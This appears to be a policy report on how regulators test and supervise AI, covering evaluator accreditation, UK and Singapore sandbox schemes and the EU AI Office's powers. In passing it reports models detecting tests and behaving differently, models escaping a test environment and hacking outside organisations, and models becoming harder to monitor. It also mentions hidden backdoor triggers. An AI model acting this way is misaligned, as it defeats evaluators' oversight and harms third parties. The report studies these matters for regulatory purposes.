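The lack of a pass mark would matter most in a market of competing laboratories. Suppose the law allowed models to complete hacking tasks of up to ten hours but set no computing budget for the test. The model that AISI put at fourteen hours on a large budget would score about two hours at a laboratory that used a small one, and would pass. To prevent this, an accreditor would have to set the budget, the tools and the time allowed for tuning prompts. Developers would then know exactly what to train for, and the method might be out of date within months.

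Radio regulators also have a useful rule for changes to approved devices. In the United States, a manufacturer need not file anything if a change does not worsen the results it reported, but it must send in new measurements if the results get worse and stay within the limits. A similar rule for AI might let the hospital reword its instructions after a short check but require full testing when the supplier replaces the model. The rule would be harder to apply to AI because nobody can reliably predict what a new round of training will do to a model, whereas an engineer can usually predict whether a new phone case will affect the antenna. The developer might therefore have to run the tests just to learn whether they were required.

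The FCC has asked whether certifiers should test some devices straight out of the box instead of relying only on the manufacturer's test mode. A similar concern arose with cars after Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Properly run laboratories passed those engines for years. Some AI models detect tests without anyone having programmed them to, so an accredited evaluator could follow its method correctly and still measure the wrong behaviour.

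The FCC's pre-approval reviews are probably the part of its system most worth copying. Private firms handle products with established test methods, and government engineers review the rest. Under the same split for AI, government engineers would handle most tests for dangerous abilities today, while a bank might already be able to have an accredited laboratory run a routine check of whether its AI assistant quotes interest rates correctly. A country that licensed private AI evaluators would therefore still need a strong hub, at least until some of the test methods were established.

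### Plans to accredit AI evaluators

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the UK government favoured certifying individual professionals in the long run but planned to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assurers need, and work on what information companies should give them. This cautious order is sensible when there are few agreed tests to accredit anyone against. A voluntary code would not have stopped a laboratory from copying its data, though, because a dishonest firm can sign one.

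In 2025 California considered a bolder plan, SB 813. Its first draft would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval if an organisation lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete. Those conditions address two of the problems in telecoms, hidden control and outdated tests. But the legal defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and the attorney general's office would have needed technical staff to spot lax certification. The bill did not become law that year.

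International standards bodies have started with companies' AI management systems, which are easier to check. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify these systems. The certifiers examine whether a company has procedures for managing AI risks and follows them. They don't measure what a model can do, so the bank's supervisor would learn something about the supplier's organisation from the certificate but very little about the loan assistant.

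In January 2026 an institute founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposed grading audits of leading AI companies by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade covers short assessments with limited access, and the highest requires continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. An "independently tested" label would not distinguish a week of testing through a public interface from a long inspection with access to the model's weights. The grades would help a medical regulator tell the two apart, but would not give anyone the right to demand the higher grade.

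Under the British and Californian plans, developers would still choose their own evaluators, as phone makers choose their laboratories. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that changing such an arrangement can make a large difference. Industrial plants there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to one group of plants, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions.

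AI developers could likewise pay into a fund, and the hub could assign an accredited evaluator and repeat some of the tests itself. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where there were many auditors and the pollution standard set the threshold for passing. Few private teams can run a demanding hacking test, and some of those already work for the developers, so the hub might have only two or three evaluators to choose from at random.

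## What sector regulators can test for themselves

Even when an evaluator is randomly assigned, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. If the bank's loan assistant offers smaller monthly payments to 83% of borrowers who have lost their jobs, any competent laboratory can measure that figure. Whether 83% is enough depends on what lenders owe customers in difficulty, and in Britain the FCA judges that. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A medical regulator has to make the same kind of judgement about missed allergies.

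### The loan assistant, question by question

A sector regulator can answer many questions about a product without access to the underlying model.

| Question about the loan assistant | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| Does it quote the right interest rate and fees? | The product and the bank's price list |
| Does it explain the help that lenders must offer to borrowers in arrears? | The product and someone who knows the rules |
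| Does its answer change when only the borrower's name changes? | The product and a set of matched questions |
| Does it notice that a customer is ill or recently bereaved? | Records of real conversations and of what happened afterwards |
| Do borrowers who use it fare better than those who speak to staff? | The bank's repayment and complaints records |
| Can a customer trick it into showing someone else's account? | The product, and preferably the supplier's list of known attacks |
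| Will it behave the same way after the supplier's next update? | The new version, before the bank switches to it |
| Did the supplier train the model on the test questions? | The supplier's training records |
| Has someone hidden a trigger in the model that changes its behaviour? | The weights, and even then the answer may be uncertain |
| What could the model do for a criminal with its safeguards off? | A version without safeguards |

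The first five questions need nothing from the supplier, and they cover most of what a borrower would complain about.

Access to a bank's records, which AISI has no power to demand, helps a sector regulator measure failures that affect few customers. Suppose 3% of the assistant's users are seriously ill or bereaved, and it fails to notice one in ten of them. A random sample of 500 conversations would include about 15 such customers and one or two failures, too few to support any conclusion. But the bank's staff later learn about many of these customers from a phone call or a death certificate. If the regulator asks for 500 conversations with customers the bank later identified, it should find about 50 failures. The true rate could be higher, because this sample leaves out anyone the bank never identified.

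The answers to most of the last five questions depend on the supplier. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents complained about secretive suppliers and unannounced updates, and worried that the FCA might blame a firm for not testing a supplier's model enough.

The FCA says firms remain responsible for third-party AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A bank that uses such AI is therefore responsible for faults it has no means of finding. Sector rules rarely help, since Schwab's team found hardly any that focus evaluation on the model itself.

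### Three trial schemes

Regulators in Britain and Singapore have tried testing products with the firms that make or use them. All three schemes below rely on volunteers.

| | AI Live Testing | AI Airlock, phase 2 | Global AI Assurance Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | FCA | UK medicines regulator | Singapore's info-communications regulator |
| Started | October 2025 | April 2025 | February 2025 |
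| Size | 15 places in two groups | 7 products from 51 applications | 17 organisations with AI products |
| Who tests | The firm, with help from the FCA and a contractor | The company | An outside testing firm |

### AI Live Testing

American bank supervisors left generative AI out of SR 26-2, but the FCA has been helping firms test generative AI since October 2025. Its AI Live Testing programme is for firms that have a working prototype and intend to launch it soon. Firms first explore the product and its risks with the FCA, then check their plan for testing it, and finally test it. Advai, a London company specialising in automated AI testing, provides technical help.

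The FCA deliberately tests AI systems rather than the underlying models. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, argues in *AI Live Testing* that the risks and benefits of AI can be understood only in a specific use. Towers counts even a firm's own evaluation methods as part of the system.

The first group of seven included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose a second group of eight, among them Barclays, Experian and UBS, to test products that include investment support, credit-score advice and agents that make payments. Scottish Widows, a pensions and insurance company, is in both groups, so 14 of the roughly 42,000 firms the FCA regulates have taken part.

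The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. On 19 October 2026, it released examples of good and poor practice that draw partly on the scheme. The examples, which cover topics such as comparing results across customer groups, introduce no new requirements. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says firms should expect closer supervision of their AI.

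Firms responding to the FCA's 2025 consultation asked whether 90% accuracy was sufficient or whether they needed 95%, and whether an AI system should match human staff or do much better. No outside laboratory can settle these questions for the FCA. The FCA could set different thresholds for different mistakes, for example by tolerating clumsy explanations more often than wrong interest rates.

The scheme's volunteers are probably not typical, because a firm that suspects its chatbot is bad has little reason to show it to the regulator. Respondents also asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from supervision, which would encourage firms to be frank. But if the FCA kept the two strictly separate, its supervisors might not hear about a dangerous product that its testers had seen.

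The FCA designed AI Live Testing for groups of about five to ten firms, and demand for this kind of close attention is likely to exceed what it can provide. The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications to its older sandbox and advice services involved AI, up from 31% in 2025.

The scheme also can't cover customers who skip the bank and ask a general-purpose chatbot. The FCA says such chatbots fall outside its remit, although a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In July 2026 it surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, as EconoTimes reported, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed financial information from AI was regulated. The FCA could act on bad advice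 from a model in a bank's app, but not on the same advice from the same model in a general-purpose chatbot.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software with a medical purpose as a medical device. Its AI Airlock began in April 2024 with a pilot that produced four case studies. The second phase, which ended in March 2026, covered seven products. Three were tested in more than one environment, and the other four went only through simulation workshops, where experts worked through possible problems.

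The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* makes clear that the companies ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. A company seeking approval has reasons to design an easy test, much as a bank has reasons to prefer an optimistic credit model.

Even so, the scheme produced some useful numbers on TORTUS, a program that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. The concern was that it might influence diagnoses as well as record what people said, which could put it in a stricter class of device. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of real-world notes went beyond the product's intended purpose without active guardrails, and 20% did so with them.

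The company also compared two safeguards in a virtual environment and in real use. One removed invented content and worked well in both. The other was meant to stop people from manipulating the program with malicious instructions. It significantly reduced out-of-scope content in the virtual tests but not in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the program. An evaluator who had run only simulated attacks would have overestimated its effect in real use.

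TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use. If that means 11 in every 1,000 statements are wrong, and errors occur independently, about one in five 20-statement notes has at least one error. A doctor may well stop looking for errors after a few weeks of mostly clean notes. Workshop participants raised this problem, and the MHRA concluded that a regulator should not treat human checking as a fixed safeguard.

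Another participant, NHS England, brought a tool that summarises patients' records at discharge, similar to the hospital's product in the opening example. Participants suggested measuring how long staff spend reviewing each summary and how much of it they change. These measures are indirect, since a short review may mean that the summary is good or that the doctor is tired, but a hospital can collect them without access to the underlying model.

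The MHRA's remit has a gap too, because products that are not medical devices fall outside it and a product can become a device gradually. Numan, a company that sells weight-loss treatment, brought an AI assistant to a workshop. Participants thought several of its features were low-risk separately but together made it look like a medical device. Members of the Airlock's expert committee also noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of devices in the lowest-risk class before they go on sale.

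An independent evaluation found that participants liked the AI Airlock but wanted the MHRA to turn its findings into clearer guidance. The health department is funding a third phase at £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026).

### Singapore's outside testers

The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media in Singapore, had outside specialists do the testing instead of the companies themselves. With its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, it matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

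In AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each product had to be in use or intended for launch, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or used it. Testers had to examine the application, not just the underlying model, and reviewing the company's procedures did not count as a test.

The AI Verify Foundation (2025) found that none of the participants had the right test data ready, so people and AI had to create realistic cases, including hostile and unusual ones. According to EDB, Singapore's investment agency, the organisers also said human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

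Testers also found it useful to look at a product's intermediate steps. If the loan assistant quotes the right interest rate from last year's price list, it will be wrong as soon as the rate changes. A tester who sees only the answer would pass it, but one who also sees the bank's records of which document the assistant looked up would find the fault, again without access to the model's weights.

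After the pilot, the regulator consulted on voluntary guidelines for testing applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the guidelines cover: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to attack. The pilot was better designed than the Airlock to produce an independent result, but it was a way to develop testing methods and a market for testing, and it gave the regulator no new way to remove a bad product.

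### How many specialists do regulators have?

In its 2024 plan for AI, Ofcom counted about 60 AI experts among its more than 100 technology specialists. The FCA reported more than 75 data scientists at around the same time. These figures aren't directly comparable, and neither is a count of evaluators, because a data scientist who searches the web for investment scams may never have tested a language model.

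Comparable counts are hard to find for the MHRA, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the FDA's workload is easier to measure. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. That year its parent department planned to cut about 3,500 of the agency's jobs.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, is at the other end of the British range. Its entire budget in 2024 was about £17 million, roughly a quarter of what AISI now has. The commission could be responsible for biased AI in lending, hiring or housing, so it arguably has more products to oversee than Ofcom does. Its budget is smaller than Ofcom's and the FCA's partly because they charge fees to the firms they regulate, while the commission depends on government money.

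In February 2024 the UK government promised regulators £10 million to help them build technical capacity, a sum that a Commons committee called insufficient that May. There seems to be no public breakdown of which regulators received money or whom they hired, so no one can say with confidence what it bought. If a dozen regulators had shared it equally, each would have had about £830,000. At £120,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, that would pay for about seven specialists for one year or two for three years.

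The government's AI action plan of January 2025 still recommended funding for regulators' AI skills and described some of the needs as urgent. The third phase of the Airlock, one programme at one regulator, will cost £3.6 million, more than a third of the whole fund.

Regulators can also hire outside experts, as the FCA does with Advai. This is quicker than recruiting and avoids civil service pay scales. But the regulator still needs a few people who can judge whether the contractor's tests are any good, especially if the contractor hopes to sell testing to the firms the regulator supervises.

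### Should a regulator test the model or its use?

Two academic papers differ on how regulators should respond. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators who test a model apart from its use will miss concrete harms. They call this the "framing trap", in which the evaluator leaves out the people and organisations around the technology.

Wang and colleagues use the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that developers can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose model, so rules for the model itself tend to rely on whatever is easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training. They would allow rules based on a model's technical features as a last resort, when rules about its use would be impractical, the danger is severe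 and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Hacking probably meets those conditions, but unfair treatment of borrowers does not.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) begins with policing, where an officer can put a general-purpose model to a new use just by writing a prompt. Uses therefore multiply much faster than anyone can test them. There is no agreed way to measure how well a model summarises a witness statement, and testing it on one use gives little indication of how it will perform on another. Having an officer check the summary doesn't solve this, because the officer must read the whole statement to find an omission, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

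Relins and Birks argue that the skill to evaluate police uses of general-purpose models is among the scarcest in the field and cannot be replicated across many forces. England and Wales alone have 43 territorial forces. Relins and Birks want forces to pause operational use of these models until an independent national body has enough evidence to decide which uses to allow. The body could suspend those uses later, for example if a supplier changed its model.

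The papers conflict over what should trigger scrutiny. Suppose a police force uses a general-purpose model only to pull dates out of burglary reports. A regulator following Wang and colleagues would ask how much harm a wrong date could do, and might allow the tool after a short test. Relins and Birks would treat the whole product as general-purpose AI, however narrow its task, and hold it back until there was evidence for that use.

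They also disagree about how much existing regulators can manage. Wang and colleagues trust the legal expertise developed in each field. Relins and Birks reply, in effect, that expertise in policing doesn't equip a regulator to test AI, and that expertise in testing general-purpose models hardly exists yet. The TORTUS results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some failures, since the company defined one, content beyond the product's purpose, and counted it in real notes. But a doctor can't tell from that count whether a note is a good account of the consultation, and Relins and Birks have a stronger case on judgements of that kind.

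The two arguments are still compatible, because Relins and Birks also want tests designed for particular police tasks. The national body they describe would cover only policing, so in a hub-and-spoke system it would be a well-staffed spoke. Its relationship to the 43 forces would resemble a banking supervisor's relationship to banks. A country could accept both papers by testing products in their setting, as Wang and colleagues recommend, and having one body in each sector do the testing.

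That would still leave a dozen sector bodies competing for the same specialists. They could share software, statistical methods and training, but sector tests cost the same however much the hub does, as in the earlier cost example, because a witness statement and a discharge summary need different markers.

A single national evaluator also has no peer to check its work, as Relins and Birks acknowledge. They propose that it publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to examine. This is necessary, but if the skill is as scarce as they say, few outsiders may be able to understand the material. Much of the evidence would also come from police files that nobody can publish. Evaluators from another sector could partly solve this by repeating some of the tests under the same secrecy rules. The MHRA's experts, for example, could notice that a test of police summaries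 never checked for omissions, even though they know little about policing.

### Pooled teams

A pooled team would let small regulators borrow specialists they can't afford to employ. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed something like this in *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a report the ICO commissioned. The institute found that regulators varied in how ready they were for AI, and recommended a shared hub to bring them together, build knowledge and give them access to experts. It wanted the hub to sit in a politically independent institution with its own research expertise.

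Britain does not appear to have built a shared testing body for its regulators. AISI has engineers, but they work on security. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings regulators together but has no laboratory. The Airlock's expert committee comes closer in that it includes academics, the ICO and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England. However, it advises on a single programme and has no standing team of testers to lend. In 2026 the Home Office set up Police.AI as a national centre for AI in policing, but Relins and Birks say no existing institution combines all the features they want.

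France has had a working version since 2020, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN). This government team of some 20 to 30 people, mostly data scientists and engineers, helps regulators and ministries examine digital platforms. The regulator keeps its legal powers, and PEReN supplies the code and analysis. PEReN has also belonged to France's institute for evaluating AI since early 2025, so it has links to people who test models as well as to regulators.

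A shared pool of specialists works better than separate teams as long as regulators need help at different times. Suppose twelve regulators each need ten specialists for one month a year. If each regulator employs two, none can assemble a team of ten. A pool of the same 24 people could run two such teams at once, and the twelve jobs would take up 120 of its 288 person-months a year.

General-purpose models make regulators more likely to request help at the same time. If a supplier replaces a model that banks, hospitals and phone companies use, twelve regulators may want a team in the same month, and the pool can serve only two of them. The pool could first run any tests they have in common, but someone would then have to decide whether to test the loan assistant or the hospital's summaries next. A regulator with even two specialists of its own could start testing the product in its sector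 while it waited for the pool.

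## How the EU divides evaluation between the AI Office and national authorities

Unlike France's pooled team, the EU AI Office has its own legal powers as well as testers. It supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems and enforce the AI Act for products and uses in their fields.

### Who supervises what

Under the original *EU AI Act*, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the model it runs on, but this power was not exclusive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this power exclusive and extended it to cases where different companies in the same group developed the system and the model. It also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that form all or part of a very large online platform or search engine.

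| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| An AI feature in a very large search engine | AI Office |
| A credit-scoring tool that another company built on the model | National financial supervisor, if a bank uses it |
| A medical device with AI in it, even from the model's developer | National authority for medical devices |

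National authorities also continue to supervise AI used in critical infrastructure and the courts, and systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. If a bank trained its own general-purpose model and built a credit-scoring tool on it, the bank's financial supervisor would still oversee the tool.

The AI Office and a national authority can both supervise the same product. If the phone company buys a help-line agent from the model's developer, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises how the phone company uses the agent. If the phone company builds the agent itself on a rented model, the national authority supervises the whole agent and the AI Office supervises only the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reasonably calls this allocation of authority complex.

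The Omnibus also changed the timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office enforcement of those duties, and its exclusive powers over some systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

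The high-risk rules for the listed uses were originally due in August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities. The hub therefore has its powers more than a year before national authorities can enforce most of the rules they are responsible for.

### The AI Office's powers over a model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which is a danger that the most capable models could pose across the EU. Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative.

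The AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. This power is probably broad enough to cover a version of the model without safeguards. But the article doesn't mention weights, and a developer would probably contest a demand for a copy of them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the AI Office can't carry out evaluations, the Commission can't use this power, which is one of its most useful. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, but the Commission would need good evidence to defend one in court.

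According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the AI Office would normally talk to the developer before any such order, and the Commission could make the developer's promises binding. A developer can also be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

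The Omnibus gave the AI Office more intrusive powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company. Articles 91 to 93 do not give the AI Office the right to enter a model developer's offices. It might learn about a model by inspecting the developer's chatbot, but the leading developers do most of their research outside the EU.

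A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons, and it allows the AI Office to investigate but doesn't oblige it to. National authorities can also call on the panel's experts, and the Omnibus aligns the fees they may have to pay with what the Commission pays.

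The AI Act also requires the Commission to designate Union AI testing support structures, which would test products for national authorities and give them technical advice. They are the closest thing in EU law to a laboratory shared by those authorities, although it is unclear whether the Commission has designated any. A support structure could test the hospital's summaries for a medical regulator, but it would have no right of its own to access the model that generates them.

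### When the fault may lie in the model

Suppose that in 2028 a Dutch bank uses a credit-scoring tool from a small software company, which built it on an American general-purpose model. The tool rejects an unusually high number of applicants who have taken parental leave, and neither the bank nor the software company knows why.

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the financial supervisor can test the tool and demand the software company's documents and data. If those checks are not enough, it can ask for the tool's source code. If it finds that the software company's own instructions caused the problem, it doesn't need the AI Office.

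If the fault remains after the company rewrites its instructions, the supervisor will want information about the model, but the company can provide only what the developer gave it. Developers must give companies that build on their models some documentation of the models' abilities and limits. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for these companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

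The supervisor has no authority over the model's developer. If it can't finish its investigation without information about the model, and has made all appropriate efforts to get that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool breaks the rules. If the Office doesn't already have the information, it can use its own powers to get it from the developer.

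The supervisor receives information, such as a description of the training data or the results of the developer's bias tests, but not access to the model. If the developer never tested how the model treats people who have taken parental leave, there may be nothing useful to send. The supervisor could then ask the Commission to use its other powers, including evaluation, but the Act sets no deadline for this and the Commission could decline.

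Consulting the AI Board could add to the delay. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. The AI Office could presumably consult it in writing before then. But if an investigation takes several months, the developer may have replaced the model before the investigation ends.

The supervisor must also protect the developer's confidential information, so it may learn what is wrong with the training data without being free to tell the software company. It may find such evidence hard to use against the company, as Ofcom may with NCSC's secrets.

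The supervisor can still protect the bank's customers by ordering the software company to correct the tool or take it off the market, without proving what in the model caused the fault. This would deal with one product, but other products built on the same model might treat parents the same way.

A different procedure applies if the developer of the model also made the product. Where the AI Office has exclusive competence, a national authority that suspects a breach must refer the case through its country's single point of contact. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

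The deadline for notifying the Commission of these contact points was August 2025, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. That month, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that officials see the contact points as important for better coordination. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, published by interface, found no clear guidance on how joint investigations would work in practice.

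The 30-day procedure covers only high-risk systems, and the three products in the opening example might not be high-risk. The bank's assistant answers customers who are behind on their loans but doesn't decide who gets credit. The hospital's summaries may not count as a medical device, and an ordinary help line is not on the list of high-risk uses. For products like these, a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, but the Commission doesn't have to answer within 30 days.

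### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 by early December 2026. Mätzler reports that on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. According to Cornelißen, the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

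By then the EU had a more urgent case. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that the member of the European Parliament responsible for the AI Act complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

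Euronews noted doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from development. The exemption would probably be a weak defence if the escaped model was already on sale, so the doubt matters more for unreleased models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission's power as covering models before release, but a developer could argue that the exemption limits that power.

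In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month several civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

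ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had already begun testing. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its tests do not appear to be Article 92 evaluations, but they let some EU officials measure the models' hacking abilities for themselves. If ENISA shares its results, the AI Office could use them to decide whether a formal evaluation is worthwhile.

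When the AI Office is checking whether a developer has met its duties, the Act requires it to try documents first, so four months without an evaluation doesn't prove that it is timid. But it has few people to do evaluations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that will use the evaluation powers at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request, and some of these staff may not be technical. The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff early in the year, but interface notes that this includes people who work on policy, research and international affairs. AISI, which has no enforcement role, has more than 100 technical staff.

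The Omnibus has given the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The preamble says the Commission should provide enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it leaves the staffing level to the EU's ordinary budget process.

The AI Office can also buy outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including work on tests for several kinds of danger. There is little public information on what the contractors have delivered. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

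The AI Office is still working out what access evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with access much like an employee's. The questions include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see models that the developer uses only internally, and when the developer may delay publication. Embedded evaluations could produce much better evidence than a few days of testing, but 36 people could not be embedded in many companies at once.

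### One national authority or thirteen

In early 2026, 17 of the 19 member states that had chosen or proposed a national design had divided the work among several authorities, according to interface. France planned to use 14 bodies, Latvia 13 and Sweden 11. Only Poland and Lithuania had chosen a single authority.

| Country | Market surveillance authorities | Who coordinates | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
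| Germany | 2 | Telecom regulator | No comparable figure |
| Netherlands | 8, in a draft law | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | No comparable figure |
| Ireland | 13 | New AI Office of Ireland | No comparable figure |
| Spain | 7 | Dedicated AI agency | About 30 staff at the agency in mid-2025 |
| Poland | 1, in a draft law | The same body | 70 posts by 2027 and about €6.2 million a year |

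Staffing figures are scarce because most countries expect existing regulators to take on the work, and it is hard to count officials who spend only part of their time on AI, such as one day a week at a medicines regulator.

Poland wants one authority because specialists are scarce, but the government scaled back the plan before it reached parliament. In September 2025 the digital ministry proposed an independent office with 100 staff and a ten-year budget of about €105 million. The finance ministry objected to the cost. The February 2026 draft reduced the budget to about €65 million and moved the staff into the digital ministry.

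The commission will make the decisions, but the ministry will control the commission's budget and manage the people who do its daily work. Although the draft guarantees their independence, those employees would still need some courage to investigate an AI project their own ministry supports.

The argument for dividing supervision among several authorities is that the harm from an AI system depends on where people use it. The Dutch draft law of April 2026 would therefore rely on existing authorities rather than create a new one, as Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* explains. The central bank and the financial markets authority would supervise AI in finance, the health inspectorate would supervise it in medical devices, and the data protection authority would supervise most other high-risk uses. The authorities would have to sign agreements on sharing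 information and interpreting the AI Act consistently.

Norway's experience with financial supervision gives some support to the Dutch view. When Norway assigned the same examiners to banks and insurers, the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency, according to the think tank interface. Banking and insurance are much closer to each other than banking and medicine, so a single AI authority could lose even more specialist knowledge. The sector regulators' seats on Poland's commission may help, but they can't replace a team that inspects banks every week.

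Ireland's 13 authorities keep their powers, and its own new AI Office is meant to supply them with central technical expertise and run a sandbox. If each authority instead hired five specialists, Ireland would need 65, nearly as many as Poland plans for about seven times the population.

### Why telecom regulators coordinate AI

Telecom regulators have prominent roles in several of these plans. Germany chose its telecom regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and Lithuania gave its communications regulator the whole job. The Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate, called the Radiocommunications Agency until 2023, will be the country's central contact point. Poland's finance ministry wanted to put the new commission inside the telecom regulator to save money.

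The choice of telecom regulators makes some sense because the AI Act borrows much of its enforcement from EU product law. These regulators already use that law to take faulty radio equipment off the market, and they employ engineers. Many also have experience with large technology companies. But testing an AI model takes different skills from withdrawing a product, and a radio engineer would need a good deal of retraining to do it.

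*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) noted that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had a broad remit but might lack AI expertise. It suggested that an existing regulator host a competence centre where lawyers and computer scientists would form teams for particular cases. The German government's bill puts such a centre in the Bundesnetzagentur to advise the other authorities. The centre could be overstretched when several authorities need help at once.

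### A European AI agency

Some of the AI Office's difficulties have led to arguments for a separate European agency. Novelli and colleagues compared three designs: a unit inside the Commission, an agency at arm's length from it, and a mixture of the two. The EU chose the first, but Novelli and colleagues preferred the mixture, in which a Commission department would work with one or more agencies.

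The main attraction of an agency is independence. The Commission promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. An official deciding whether to recall an American model might come under pressure from colleagues negotiating a trade deal. An agency with its own director and budget would be somewhat better protected, and its testers might find it easier to publish an unwelcome result.

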